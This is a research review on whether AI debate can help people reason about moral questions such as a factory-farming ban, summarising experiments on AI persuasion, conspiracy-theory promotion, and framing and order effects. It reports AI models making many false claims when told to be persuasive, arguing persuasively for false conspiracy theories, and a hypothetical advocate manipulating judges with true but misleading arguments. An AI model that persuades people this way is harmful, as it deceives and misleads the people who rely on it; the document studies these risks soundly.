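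One sign that a debate has succeeded is that it removes a bias nearly everyone recognises as a bias. Irving and colleagues proposed a test of this kind in 2018, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives an example. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out around 5,000 résumés, some with White-sounding names and others with African American-sounding names. The name affected how often employers replied, even when the résumés were otherwise identical. An experimenter could have people judge résumés after a short debate and see whether the name still affects their judgments. The experimenter would not need to know which applicants deserve the job, because most people agree that the name should not matter.

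A judge could pass this test by turning everyone down. The imaginary advocate has a similar effect on a different problem. Many people object to treatment of dogs that they accept for pigs, which some philosophers would call a bias. The advocate removes this bias completely by convincing people that neither animal has any moral claim on them.

Researchers can also reword a case and see whether the verdict changes. If our reader supports a ban on "intensive confinement" but opposes a ban on "modern indoor farming", her verdict depends on something besides her reasons. Rewording is a good way to catch such failures, but a consistent verdict is weak evidence of good judgment, because someone who applies a simple doctrine will give the same answer however the question is phrased. A thoughtful judge who is torn between the pigs and the farmers might be less consistent.

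Agreement between judges is an attractive test because it is easy to measure, but it can have several causes. If nineteen out of twenty people support the ban after separate debates, they may have heard good arguments, share a prejudice, or have fallen for the same trick. Letting the judges confer does not solve the problem. The later study by Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar judges, members in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, although the pattern reversed in diverse panels. The imaginary advocate would also produce perfect agreement. If reflective equilibrium is the standard, some disagreement between judges may be a sign that nobody has pushed them toward one answer.

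Checking whether the judge still endorses her opinion later is a more demanding test, especially if she first hears the other side and learns how the advocate influenced her. But a successful manipulator may have changed the standards she uses to review that opinion. Someone persuaded of the doctrine about agreements could hear the objection about babies a month later and sincerely reply that parents make agreements on their children's behalf. Telling the judge what the advocate concealed would be a better test, but someone would have to know what that was.

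Another approach is to compare AI's influence with that of a process people already trust. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and reports its opinions before and after. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four such polls as a benchmark. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six AI models about either policies from the polls or travel. Across 65 proposals, the conversations about policy tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had, while the conversations about travel did not.

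The resemblance was only partial. On questions about American politics, opinions moved closer together in the polls but slightly further apart after the AI conversations, though the latter change was not clearly different from the travel group's. These were conversations with a single chatbot, but researchers could compare debates with the polls in the same way. The imaginary advocate would probably fail that test unless the citizens in the poll had happened to move towards its conclusion.

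Hewitt and colleagues advise against training AI systems to match the polls, because a system could produce the same change of opinion by very different means. An advocate trained on the poll results would only need to learn which way the citizens' opinions had moved, and could then use whatever arguments moved a judge in that direction.

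## Are the most persuasive AI arguments also the best ones?

An AI advocate rewarded only for persuading the judge has a reason to use whichever arguments are most persuasive. If those also tend to be the best arguments, a debate between persuasive systems should favour the better case. Researchers have run several large experiments on what makes AI persuasive, but in nearly all of them a single AI argued one side unopposed.

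Suppose an advocate argues that a ban on factory farming would be wrong because it would raise the price of eggs, which already cost more than last year. Both claims about prices could be accurate, but the argument would still be poor because it ignores the hens' welfare. Another advocate might reason well from a false claim about how many hens live in cages. Experimenters therefore have to measure separately how far people's views move, how accurate the claims are, and how good the reasoning is. Changes of view are easy to measure, and AI models with web search can do most of the fact-checking. There is no agreed way to score reasoning, and the largest experiments assessed it only by asking listeners how strong the arguments seemed.

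### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. They preregistered the experiments, filing their plans before collecting any data. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person who argued for it, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

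The human persuaders had every encouragement to do well. Some had come through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers typically had around 10,000 conversations behind them. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, in points, compared with a chat about a neutral topic:

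| Persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

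Hackenburg and colleagues then invited the debaters back, and 43 came. Over two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and looked up what it would have said in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims in each conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could easily be due to chance, and they were still 4.1 points less persuasive than the AI.

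The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The estimated difference was then 0.0 points, give or take 1.7. The AI normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters had taken about a minute and a half to write 54. Its lead seems to have come from how much it could say, since it had no advantage when it had to choose a few points to fit the same space as a person.

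The restriction cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were poor at telling true claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated with how much they felt the other party had lied or made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with feeling that they had learned a lot.

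Style mattered less than one might expect. The AI used fewer emphatic words than people did, and adjusting for this did not reduce its lead. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts. The number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of words. So the AI's lead appears to come from the amount of content it offered rather than the quality of that content.

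Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why making more claims is more persuasive. People may give each claim a little weight, as they should with evidence. A longer list is also more likely to include a point that a particular listener cares about. Or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing any of them. An advocate with thirty-seven good points about factory farming deserves to persuade more than one with twelve if people weigh the claims, but if people only count them, an advocate can be more persuasive just by adding weak claims.

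In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, compared with a neutral conversation. These sums are small, but they show that the AI changed behaviour as well as questionnaire answers.

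### More information and less accuracy

An earlier British study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), found the link between persuasion and information. It is also the source of Simon's figure of ten points. The researchers had 76,977 people discuss political issues with one of 19 models. They gave the models eight different instructions. One was "Be as persuasive as you can", and others were to tell stories or appeal to the listener's own moral values.

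Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Telling it to fit the argument to the listener's moral values worked less well than the basic instruction. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point.

The researchers also checked 466,769 claims with an AI model that could search the web, after confirming that its ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81% of the claims were accurate. But the instruction to use facts made some models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. In the set-ups the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the AI made about 22 claims per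 conversation and nearly 30% were inaccurate, compared with about six claims and 16% inaccurate in an average set-up.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Across the whole study, they found no sign that false claims increased persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. A likely explanation for the errors is that a model trying to produce as many facts as possible runs out of accurate ones. That is mildly reassuring about the models' methods, but it doesn't help the listener much, since someone who talked to GPT-4o under the information instruction heard more than 25 claims, and on average nine or ten of them were wrong.

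Persuasion and accuracy don't always conflict. Training open models on transcripts of successful conversations made their claims about five percentage points more accurate without changing how persuasive the models were. In their 2026 experiments with newer models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Developers who care about accuracy can apparently improve it, but a person who chooses between two advocates by how convincing they are won't push developers to do so.

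### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Many of the political proposals had no agreed right answer, so these studies can't show whether an AI persuades better when it is right. Conspiracy theories offer a cleaner test because most of them are false. Landes and colleagues recount that in 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand used short exchanges with ChatGPT to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect had not significantly faded two months later. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to theories that were still developing.

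However, those experiments only had the AI argue for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested both directions. They had 3,996 Americans each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with an AI that argued either for it or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. The figures below are changes in belief on a scale of 100:

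| Model | When it argued for the theory | When it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

When the researchers let the models lie, the models argued for false positions about as persuasively as for true ones on average. In the experiments with GPT-4o that allowed lying, participants even rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative. This may be partly because they had picked theories they half believed, so the AI arguing for a theory was agreeing with them. Whatever the reason, listeners' ratings of an argument's strength are a poor measure of its quality.

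The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their theory, the case against it also changed what they were willing to share far more than the case for it did. People may be more careful about what they repeat than about what they privately believe.

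Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success in promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds but did not significantly change its success in refuting them. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it never really did, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it listed the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it kept nearly two-thirds of its usual effect, which it could do by choosing true but misleading statements. For example, an AI could describe real occasions on which governments hid things from the public and leave the listener to conclude that they are hiding something about the trails behind aircraft.

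GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, even though it was allowed to invent evidence. In most of these conversations it argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. That is good behaviour for a public chatbot but would be awkward in a moral debate, because a system that argues only for what it considers right cannot represent both sides.

As in the British study, more false claims did not mean more persuasion. When the models promoted a theory, 89% of Gemini's checkable claims were false, compared with 41% of Claude's, but Claude shifted people's beliefs at least as much.

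After the conversations that promoted a theory, a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19 points, ending about six points lower than at the start. This looks promising for debate, where an opponent has a strong incentive to correct false claims. But the researchers also told participants that the first AI had misled them, and a judge in a debate wouldn't be told that.

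### Do stronger moral arguments persuade more?

A fact-checker can't assess the claim that a pig's pain matters less than a person's, so to test whether people respond to the quality of a moral argument, researchers have to decide beforehand which arguments are strong. They can't simply rely on an AI grader to decide, because the models that Carro and colleagues tested in 2025 wrote higher-rated arguments for the side on which they were less persuasive.

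Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) wrote the arguments themselves and chose a difficult case, in which an adult brother and sister have consensual sex. People tend to condemn this immediately and to resist arguments in its defence. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong, and some had extra time to think. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only if they had extra time.

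If this holds generally, it is very good news for anyone who designs tools for moral deliberation, because it would mean that people can tell better moral arguments from worse ones, even on a subject that disgusts them, as long as nobody rushes them. But the evidence is thin. The same paper reported that people who had thought harder about a short test of reflective thinking went on to make more utilitarian judgments. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to replicate the paper. It describes only one of them, which concerns the reflection test and so does not count directly against the result about the siblings. But the original experiment and the two preregistered replications with Czech students in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) all used the siblings, so they can't show whether stronger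 arguments are also more persuasive on a question like factory farming.

Research on AI advice is less encouraging. Landes and colleagues found that adding good reasons to a bare recommendation did not significantly increase its effect. In one of their dilemmas, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds an online buyer who will pay $300. A bare recommendation to make the selfish choice moved answers about seven points in that direction on a 100-point scale. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated at the lower price, moved them about seven points the other way.

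The adviser's record had no detectable effect either. In another of their experiments, participants first asked the chatbot for advice on problems of their own choosing. It gave some of them ridiculous answers, such as telling one person whose teammates were not doing their share to try interpretive dance and potted plants. People rated this version as far less trustworthy, but its advice about the dilemma moved them just as much as the competent version's did. Seeing the mistakes for themselves didn't protect these participants, so an advocate in a debate may not reduce its opponent's influence by showing that it has been wrong before.

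*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) also found that moral advice influenced people even without a supporting argument. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), by contrast, AI recommendations that came with reasoning influenced moral judgments about as much as social pressure from other people did, while unexplained recommendations had less effect. The reasoning may have worked partly by making the AI look like an authority, and not only through the arguments themselves. In interviews, many of those who had received the reasoning mentioned the AI's superior intellect, its access to humanity's ethical norms and its freedom from emotional bias.

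The choice of the laptop dilemma may also explain why the reasons made little difference. Everyone already knows why someone might want an extra hundred dollars and why it is good to keep a promise, so four sentences on the subject add almost nothing to a bare recommendation. But most people have not heard the main arguments about factory farming, and a good one might well change their minds by telling them something new. The obvious test would be to give people strong and weak AI arguments on an unfamiliar moral question and vary how long they have to think, but nobody has run it yet.

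### Would anyone listen outside a laboratory?

The participants in these experiments had agreed to read what the AI wrote, usually for money. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that this makes persuasion unusually easy, and that there is almost no sign of AI persuasion outside experiments. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign that used a chatbot to message voters reported that 1.7% replied. Tadepalli also points out that none of the covert influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject, in 2024, had reached much of a real audience.

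Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, and results from advertisements may not apply to conversations, which Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. The chatbot campaign is more informative. Very few voters replied, but 10% to 20% of those who did stayed engaged for an hour or more, far longer than the typical 14-minute conversation in the policy experiments. Simon, who also sees attention as the limiting factor, cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. This would save campaigns money but would not transform politics.

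The objection applies much less to someone who has sat down to deliberate, since she has already given the AI her attention. She might still be harder to sway than the participants were, because she cares about the answer, while they were discussing a topic someone else had chosen. She can also stop to look things up, and she can take as long as she likes. In the siblings experiment, strong arguments did better than weak ones when participants had time to think. Knowing about the subject seems to help a little too. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about an issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

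But people can pay attention to an argument without checking it. The participants in those experiments read long messages packed with information, felt that they had learned from them, and could not tell which claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the length and speed of the AI's replies may have left people less opportunity to think of objections. Someone who talks all evening with an eager, well-informed advocate could absorb more of the same material, and the extra time will help her only if she spends some of it away from the advocate.

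The effects also fade over time. In the 2025 study, a bit over a third of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people they had tested five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to tell from zero. The conversations about Save the Children no longer had a detectable influence on donations after four and a half months.

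Perhaps the effect faded because people thought the matter over and rejected what the AI told them, or perhaps they forgot most of it and drifted back to their old opinions. A cooling-off period would improve their judgment if they reconsidered, but if they forgot, they would lose the good arguments along with the bad. Either way, most of the effect will probably still be there when a person who talks to an advocate on Sunday votes on a farming ban on Thursday.

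## How do framing, order and fluency sway people who judge moral arguments?

Suppose 600,000 sows live in crates and a new law would free a third of them. One advocate could truthfully say that the law will free 200,000 sows, and the other could just as truthfully say that it will leave 400,000 locked up. Each advocate also decides which example to give first and how plainly to write.

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by wording that leaves the relevant facts the same. An order effect is a change caused by the sequence in which cases or arguments appear. Fluency is how easy a text is to read and process, which can affect judgment apart from what the text says. Psychologists have mostly studied these effects with short moral puzzles. They matter for debate because an advocate can use any of them without saying anything false, so an opponent that only checks facts would find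 nothing to correct.

### Lives saved and lives lost

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known framing experiment in 1981. Participants chose between two programmes for fighting a disease that was about to kill 600 people. In one version, the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The other version described the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. The first programme was preferred by 72% of people who read the version about saving lives, but by only 22% of those who read the version about deaths.

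In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described moral choices in positive or negative terms. In the experiments that showed each wording to different people, the average effect was half a standard deviation. On a question that would otherwise split people evenly, that is roughly the difference between 39% and 61% support.

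The true effect is probably smaller, because journals tend to publish striking results. McDonald and colleagues found a suspicious cluster of studies that had only just reached statistical significance, and few small studies with weak effects. When they estimated what the missing studies would have shown, the average effect fell to 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly the difference between 45% and 55% support. This correction is rough, since it assumes that the published and unpublished results together would be spread symmetrically. The effect appeared whether or not a scenario put human lives at risk. Before the correction, it was 0.51 for scenarios that did and 0.43 for those that did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

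An effect of this size still leaves many judgments unchanged. According to McDonald and colleagues, Demaree-Cotton's *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016) compared the share of people who gave a particular answer under each wording. It concluded from the gap that about 80% of moral intuitions stay the same when the wording changes, which would make them fairly reliable.

McDonald and colleagues object that her review missed many published studies and that the gap cannot show how likely any one person is to change their mind. If 60% of one group supports a ban under one wording and 40% of another group supports it under a different wording, perhaps 20% of people would switch if they saw the other wording. But 35% might switch in one direction and 15% in the other, which would produce the same gap even though half of the people changed their answer. So a gap of 20 points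 means that at most 80% of judgments are stable.

In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) showed the same people both wordings for four types of framing effect and concluded that the case against the reliability of some moral judgments had become stronger. Sinnott-Armstrong also worked on the meta-analysis and had argued since at least 2008 that framing effects undermine trust in moral intuitions, so neither study is a neutral assessment of the dispute.

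Framing can also matter when nobody switches sides. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that even if people's moral intuitions are fairly stable, framing changes how strongly they hold them. Someone who is certain that factory farming is wrong will presumably still think so however an advocate frames the numbers. But for an undecided reader, a small change in the strength of an intuition could be enough to decide the debate.

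### Which case comes first

Research on order effects has relied heavily on the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can flip a switch that sends it down a sidetrack, where it will kill one person instead. In another, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Most people think pushing the hiker is worse.

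Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases influenced philosophers about as much as it influenced other people, even though moral philosophers have discussed these cases for decades. The result surprised them, and they tried to eliminate the effect. For *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In some versions, a lever dropped the victim through a trapdoor, so nobody had to push.

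People who saw the switch first gave it an average rating of 3.2, on the good side of neutral, while those who had already judged the push or the trapdoor gave it 4.2. Ratings of pushing changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. As a result, the share of people who rated pushing and switching as equally bad rose from 24% to 45% when pushing came first.

Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order effect was no smaller. It was also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the problem. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two actions alike rose from 26% to 56%, compared with 42% to 52% among the other philosophers.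 This doesn't show that order sways specialists more, because the comparison included only 99 of them and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

The philosophers also answered versions of the disease problem, and were no less swayed by its wording than the other academics. When the first problem they saw mentioned deaths, 79% chose the gamble, compared with 32% when it mentioned lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

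The evidence is mixed on whether the order in which philosophers judge cases also affects which general principles they accept afterwards. In the 2012 study, it did. For example, philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect, 62% of the time after one order and 46% after the other. The 2015 study found no such difference (59% and 62%). The effect on judgments about particular cases has held up better, and a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, reports that later studies have confirmed it.

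The pattern looks like an attempt to be consistent. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker may notice that the switch also sacrifices one person for five, and so judge it more harshly. Their view of the switch changes because they held it less firmly than their view of pushing. An advocate could use this on our reader, who is probably less sure about pigs than about many other animals. The ban's supporter would first ask her about a man who kicks his dog, while the opponent would first ask about a farmer who poisons the rats in his grain store. Each would then ask her to be consistent about pigs.

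Neither would be cheating, since comparing cases is how people work towards reflective equilibrium. But the two comparisons lead to different conclusions, and the reader may accept the conclusion of whichever comparison she hears first, without realising that she could have started with the other.

### Easy reading

The evidence on fluency is much thinner. Laham, Alter and Goodwin (2009), in *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer*, had people rate moral violations, such as a family eating their dead dog, described in fonts that were easy or hard to read. People judged an act less harshly when its description was unexpectedly easy to read than when it was unexpectedly hard. The proposed explanation is that easy reading feels pleasant, and readers transfer some of that feeling to what they are reading about.

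In *Disfluent fonts lead to more utilitarian decisions in moral dilemmas* (2018), Spears, Fernández-Linsenbarth and colleagues gave 51 psychology students in Granada dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying child to save a group of people in hiding. The students found the sacrifice slightly more acceptable when the text was in pale italics, rating it 3.3 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.0 when the font was clear. The difference appeared only among students who saw the pale italics first.

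This experiment asked people what to do in a dilemma, while the earlier one asked them to judge what someone else had done, so it wasn't a replication. Still, easy reading made people more lenient in the earlier study, while hard reading made them more willing to approve of a killing in this one. Spears and colleagues explain their result by proposing that a difficult font makes people think more analytically, though they acknowledge that other researchers have failed to replicate some of the evidence for this. Both studies' explanations could be right, but together they give little basis for predicting which way a hard-to-read argument would push a judge.

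The readability of a font is also only a proxy for the clarity of prose. If clear prose does help, it will help positions with simple arguments more. "This is cruel and we should stop it" is easy to read, but an argument that depends on how shoppers respond to the price of imported pork is hard to follow even when it is written well.

### Adding rhetoric to an AI debate

Liu and colleagues' experiment with detective stories comes closest to testing effects like these in AI debate. In one story, a party guest steals a diamond necklace that a rich woman left on her bed. The thief's pointed heels leave dents in the carpet. The innocent suspect is a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. One advocate accused the thief and the other accused the colonel, in front of judges who had not read the story.

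Each debate had six turns. Both advocates first recounted the facts that suited them, then made their arguments, then replied. They could choose which facts to mention but could not invent any. The researchers wrote one plain debate for each of four stories, and then rewrote the argument and reply of one advocate using one of four techniques:

| Technique | What the advocate did | Shift towards that advocate, in percentage points |
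|---|---|---|
| Extra length | Added another reason and the facts to support it | 11.1 |
| Anchoring | Treated one early point as the standard for judging everything else | 9.2 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or forensic language | 7.2 |
| Fallacies | Used a flawed pattern of reasoning, such as generalising from a single incident | 7.1 |

They applied every technique to each side of every story, in two versions. Together with the plain debates, this made 68 dialogues. Each of the 369 participants judged one dialogue and earned a small bonus if they identified the culprit.

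The overall shift of 8.6 points has a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. No single technique had a statistically significant effect, since only about 75 people judged each one. There was also no evidence that one technique worked better than another, so the ranking in the table could easily be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues tested each rewritten dialogue on six AI judges before showing it to people. They kept it only if at least one judge switched to the side with the rhetoric and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated another version. The 8.6 points therefore estimate the effect of rhetoric after the failed attempts have been discarded. This makes the result a poor guide to the effect of jargon in general, but more realistic for an advocate that can test its arguments before using them.

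Extra length may not count as a trick here, because the longer argument contained a real additional reason. A judge who found two reasons better than one was not necessarily making a mistake. Being swayed by the jargon or the fallacies is harder to defend.

The side that spoke first won 71% of the plain debates. It won 67% when it used the rhetorical techniques and 50% when its opponent used them. The techniques therefore seem to have helped the second speaker catch up, but there is no sign that they helped the first speaker. However, only 72 people judged the plain debates, and a different sample might have given a figure lower than 71%.

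In Liu and colleagues' experiment with detective stories, judges were right 63% of the time when the advocate accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers read this as a strong order effect. But the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and the innocent suspect's accuser always spoke first in the other two, so the comparison is partly between different stories, some of which were much harder than others. In a 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, which varied the order for the same questions, the AI judge tended to favour the second speaker. Swapping the speakers within each detective story would show whether people favour the first.

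Overall, the judges identified the culprit about 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Their accuracy was also close to chance in the plain debates. The researchers had paired each culprit with the innocent suspect whom readers of the story found most suspicious, and the advocates didn't make the choice easier. Because the judges had so little idea of the answer, they may have been unusually open to rhetoric. In that respect they were more like our reader than like someone checking a quotation.

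### What the judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, the judges said whether either side had argued in a biased way. In the debates with added rhetoric, 55% said they had noticed bias. Many of them were probably guessing, because 49% said the same in the plain debates. Only 30% correctly identified the side with the rhetoric, and only 11% identified the technique.

Judges who correctly identified the side using the rhetoric voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other judges. Noticing the rhetoric may have helped them resist it. But judges identified the side only after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to see bias in a side they have already rejected.

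Even if noticing the rhetoric helped judges resist it, it didn't make them more accurate. Those who noticed were right 52% of the time, and the others 51%. Resistance could also lead to mistakes, because Liu and colleagues gave the rhetoric to the right side as often as to the wrong one, and a judge might mark down a correct accusation for its pompous language. Familiarity with the technique didn't protect judges either, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

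Most of the judges explained their decisions. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. In the necklace story, 29 of the 34 who relied on it found the thief, while only 4 of the other 16 did. Many of those who got it wrong had reasoned from the colonel's large pockets. In a story about a missing quarterback, though, the judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others, and in the remaining two stories hardly anyone mentioned it. Relying on physical evidence may have helped some judges find the culprit, but it didn't make them immune to rhetoric, since they sided with the added rhetoric 69% of the time, at least as often as everyone else.

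### Would it help if the opponent pointed it out?

When Liu and colleagues rewrote one side of a debate to add rhetoric, they left the other side's turns as they were in the plain version, so the opponent could not respond to the changes. No advocate pointed out that the jargon was empty or that a conclusion did not follow. The experiment therefore shows what rhetoric can do when the opponent does not challenge it.

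An opponent would probably do best against a fallacy, because it can point to the faulty step. Suppose the ban's supporter describes a farm where workers beat the pigs, then says the whole industry is like that. The description may be accurate, but the opponent can ask how many other farms inspectors have visited and what they found. Jargon should also be fairly easy to counter. If an advocate warns of "adverse distributional incidence in the protein sector", its opponent can explain that poor families would pay more for meat.

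When an advocate adds reasons, its opponent has to use part of its own turn to answer each one. That is one argument for limiting how much advocates can write.

An opponent can counter a frame by supplying the other half of the description. When one advocate says that the law leaves 400,000 sows in crates, the other can reply that 600,000 are in them today. The reader can then see that both advocates are talking about the same law. Hearing both kinds of wording may not be enough. In the 2015 study, everyone answered one problem about lives saved and another about deaths, and their second answers moved towards the middle, as though the first wording still influenced them. But the two problems concerned different disasters, so participants never saw two descriptions of the same one side by side, as readers of a debate could.

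Order effects are harder to correct, because the judge has already heard the first example by the time the opponent can object. The opponent can counter the example of the dog with the rats in the grain store, but it can't make her forget the dog. Varying who speaks first across debates would stop one side from always having this advantage, but someone who watches only one debate still hears the arguments in one order.

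There is very little an opponent can say about fluency. "My opponent writes well" is not an objection to anything the opponent wrote.

General warnings do not look promising. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half their participants to think about other ways of describing each case, and the instruction made no difference. An opponent in a debate can be more specific, by quoting a sentence and saying what is wrong with it, but we don't yet know whether that works on moral questions.

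Letting advocates challenge each other's wording could also backfire, because a dishonest advocate can accuse an honest one of using emotive language or hiding behind technical terms. Such an accusation might well succeed, since about half the judges in the plain debates already thought they saw bias where the researchers had added none.

### When the wording is a reason

People are sometimes right to change their minds when they hear something described differently. If one advocate says that sows live in "individual accommodation" and the other says that they can't turn around, the second description includes a fact that the first left out. A reader who changes her mind because of that fact has learned something relevant, so this isn't a framing effect.

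Cases are harder when both descriptions are accurate and the listener knows all the facts. McDonald and colleagues cite an experiment on trolley problems by Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in which more people agreed to act when the options were described in terms of saving rather than killing. The meta-analysis counts this kind of result as a framing effect. But flipping the switch both saves five people and kills one. Someone who believes in a special duty not to kill would say that the word "kill" draws attention to what matters most, while a utilitarian who cares only about the number of survivors would say that it distracts from what matters most. As with pity for the sow, whether the wording misleads depends on the moral question itself.

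Even the disease problem may not show that people choose irrationally. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, it makes sense to take the certain option in the first case and gamble in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem people saw as on the first, but it did not. Experts who knew that the numbers were meant to be exact should also have been less affected, and they weren't. Schwitzgebel and Cushman allow that the choices may be rational on some other interpretation.

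A speaker's choice of words can be informative. If a friend who works on a pig farm says that one piglet in ten dies before weaning, rather than that nine in ten survive, her listener may reasonably infer that she thinks the number of deaths is high. This inference depends on her having chosen her words because of what she thinks about the deaths. An advocate chooses its words to win, and would stress the deaths or the survivors depending on which side it was on. Inferring a speaker's opinion from their wording usually serves a judge well, but it is a mistake when the speaker is an advocate.

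One way to tell a reason from a mere frame is to show the judge both descriptions side by side and ask whether she still cares about the difference. Once our reader sees that freeing 200,000 sows and leaving 400,000 in crates are the same policy, she will probably agree that the wording shouldn't affect her vote. But someone who reads that flipping the switch saves five people and kills one may still think it matters that she would be killing somebody. If so, the word "kill" has drawn her attention to something she regards as a reason.

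This test relies on people having a steadier sense of which features matter than of what to conclude from them. There is a little evidence that they do. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing did not affect people's intuitions about whether particular features of a case were morally relevant. If that holds up, a judge could use the test to discard a misleading frame without first settling the moral question. She would still have to decide how much each relevant feature counts, and the wording might influence that decision.

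## Do equally skilled advocates cancel each other out?

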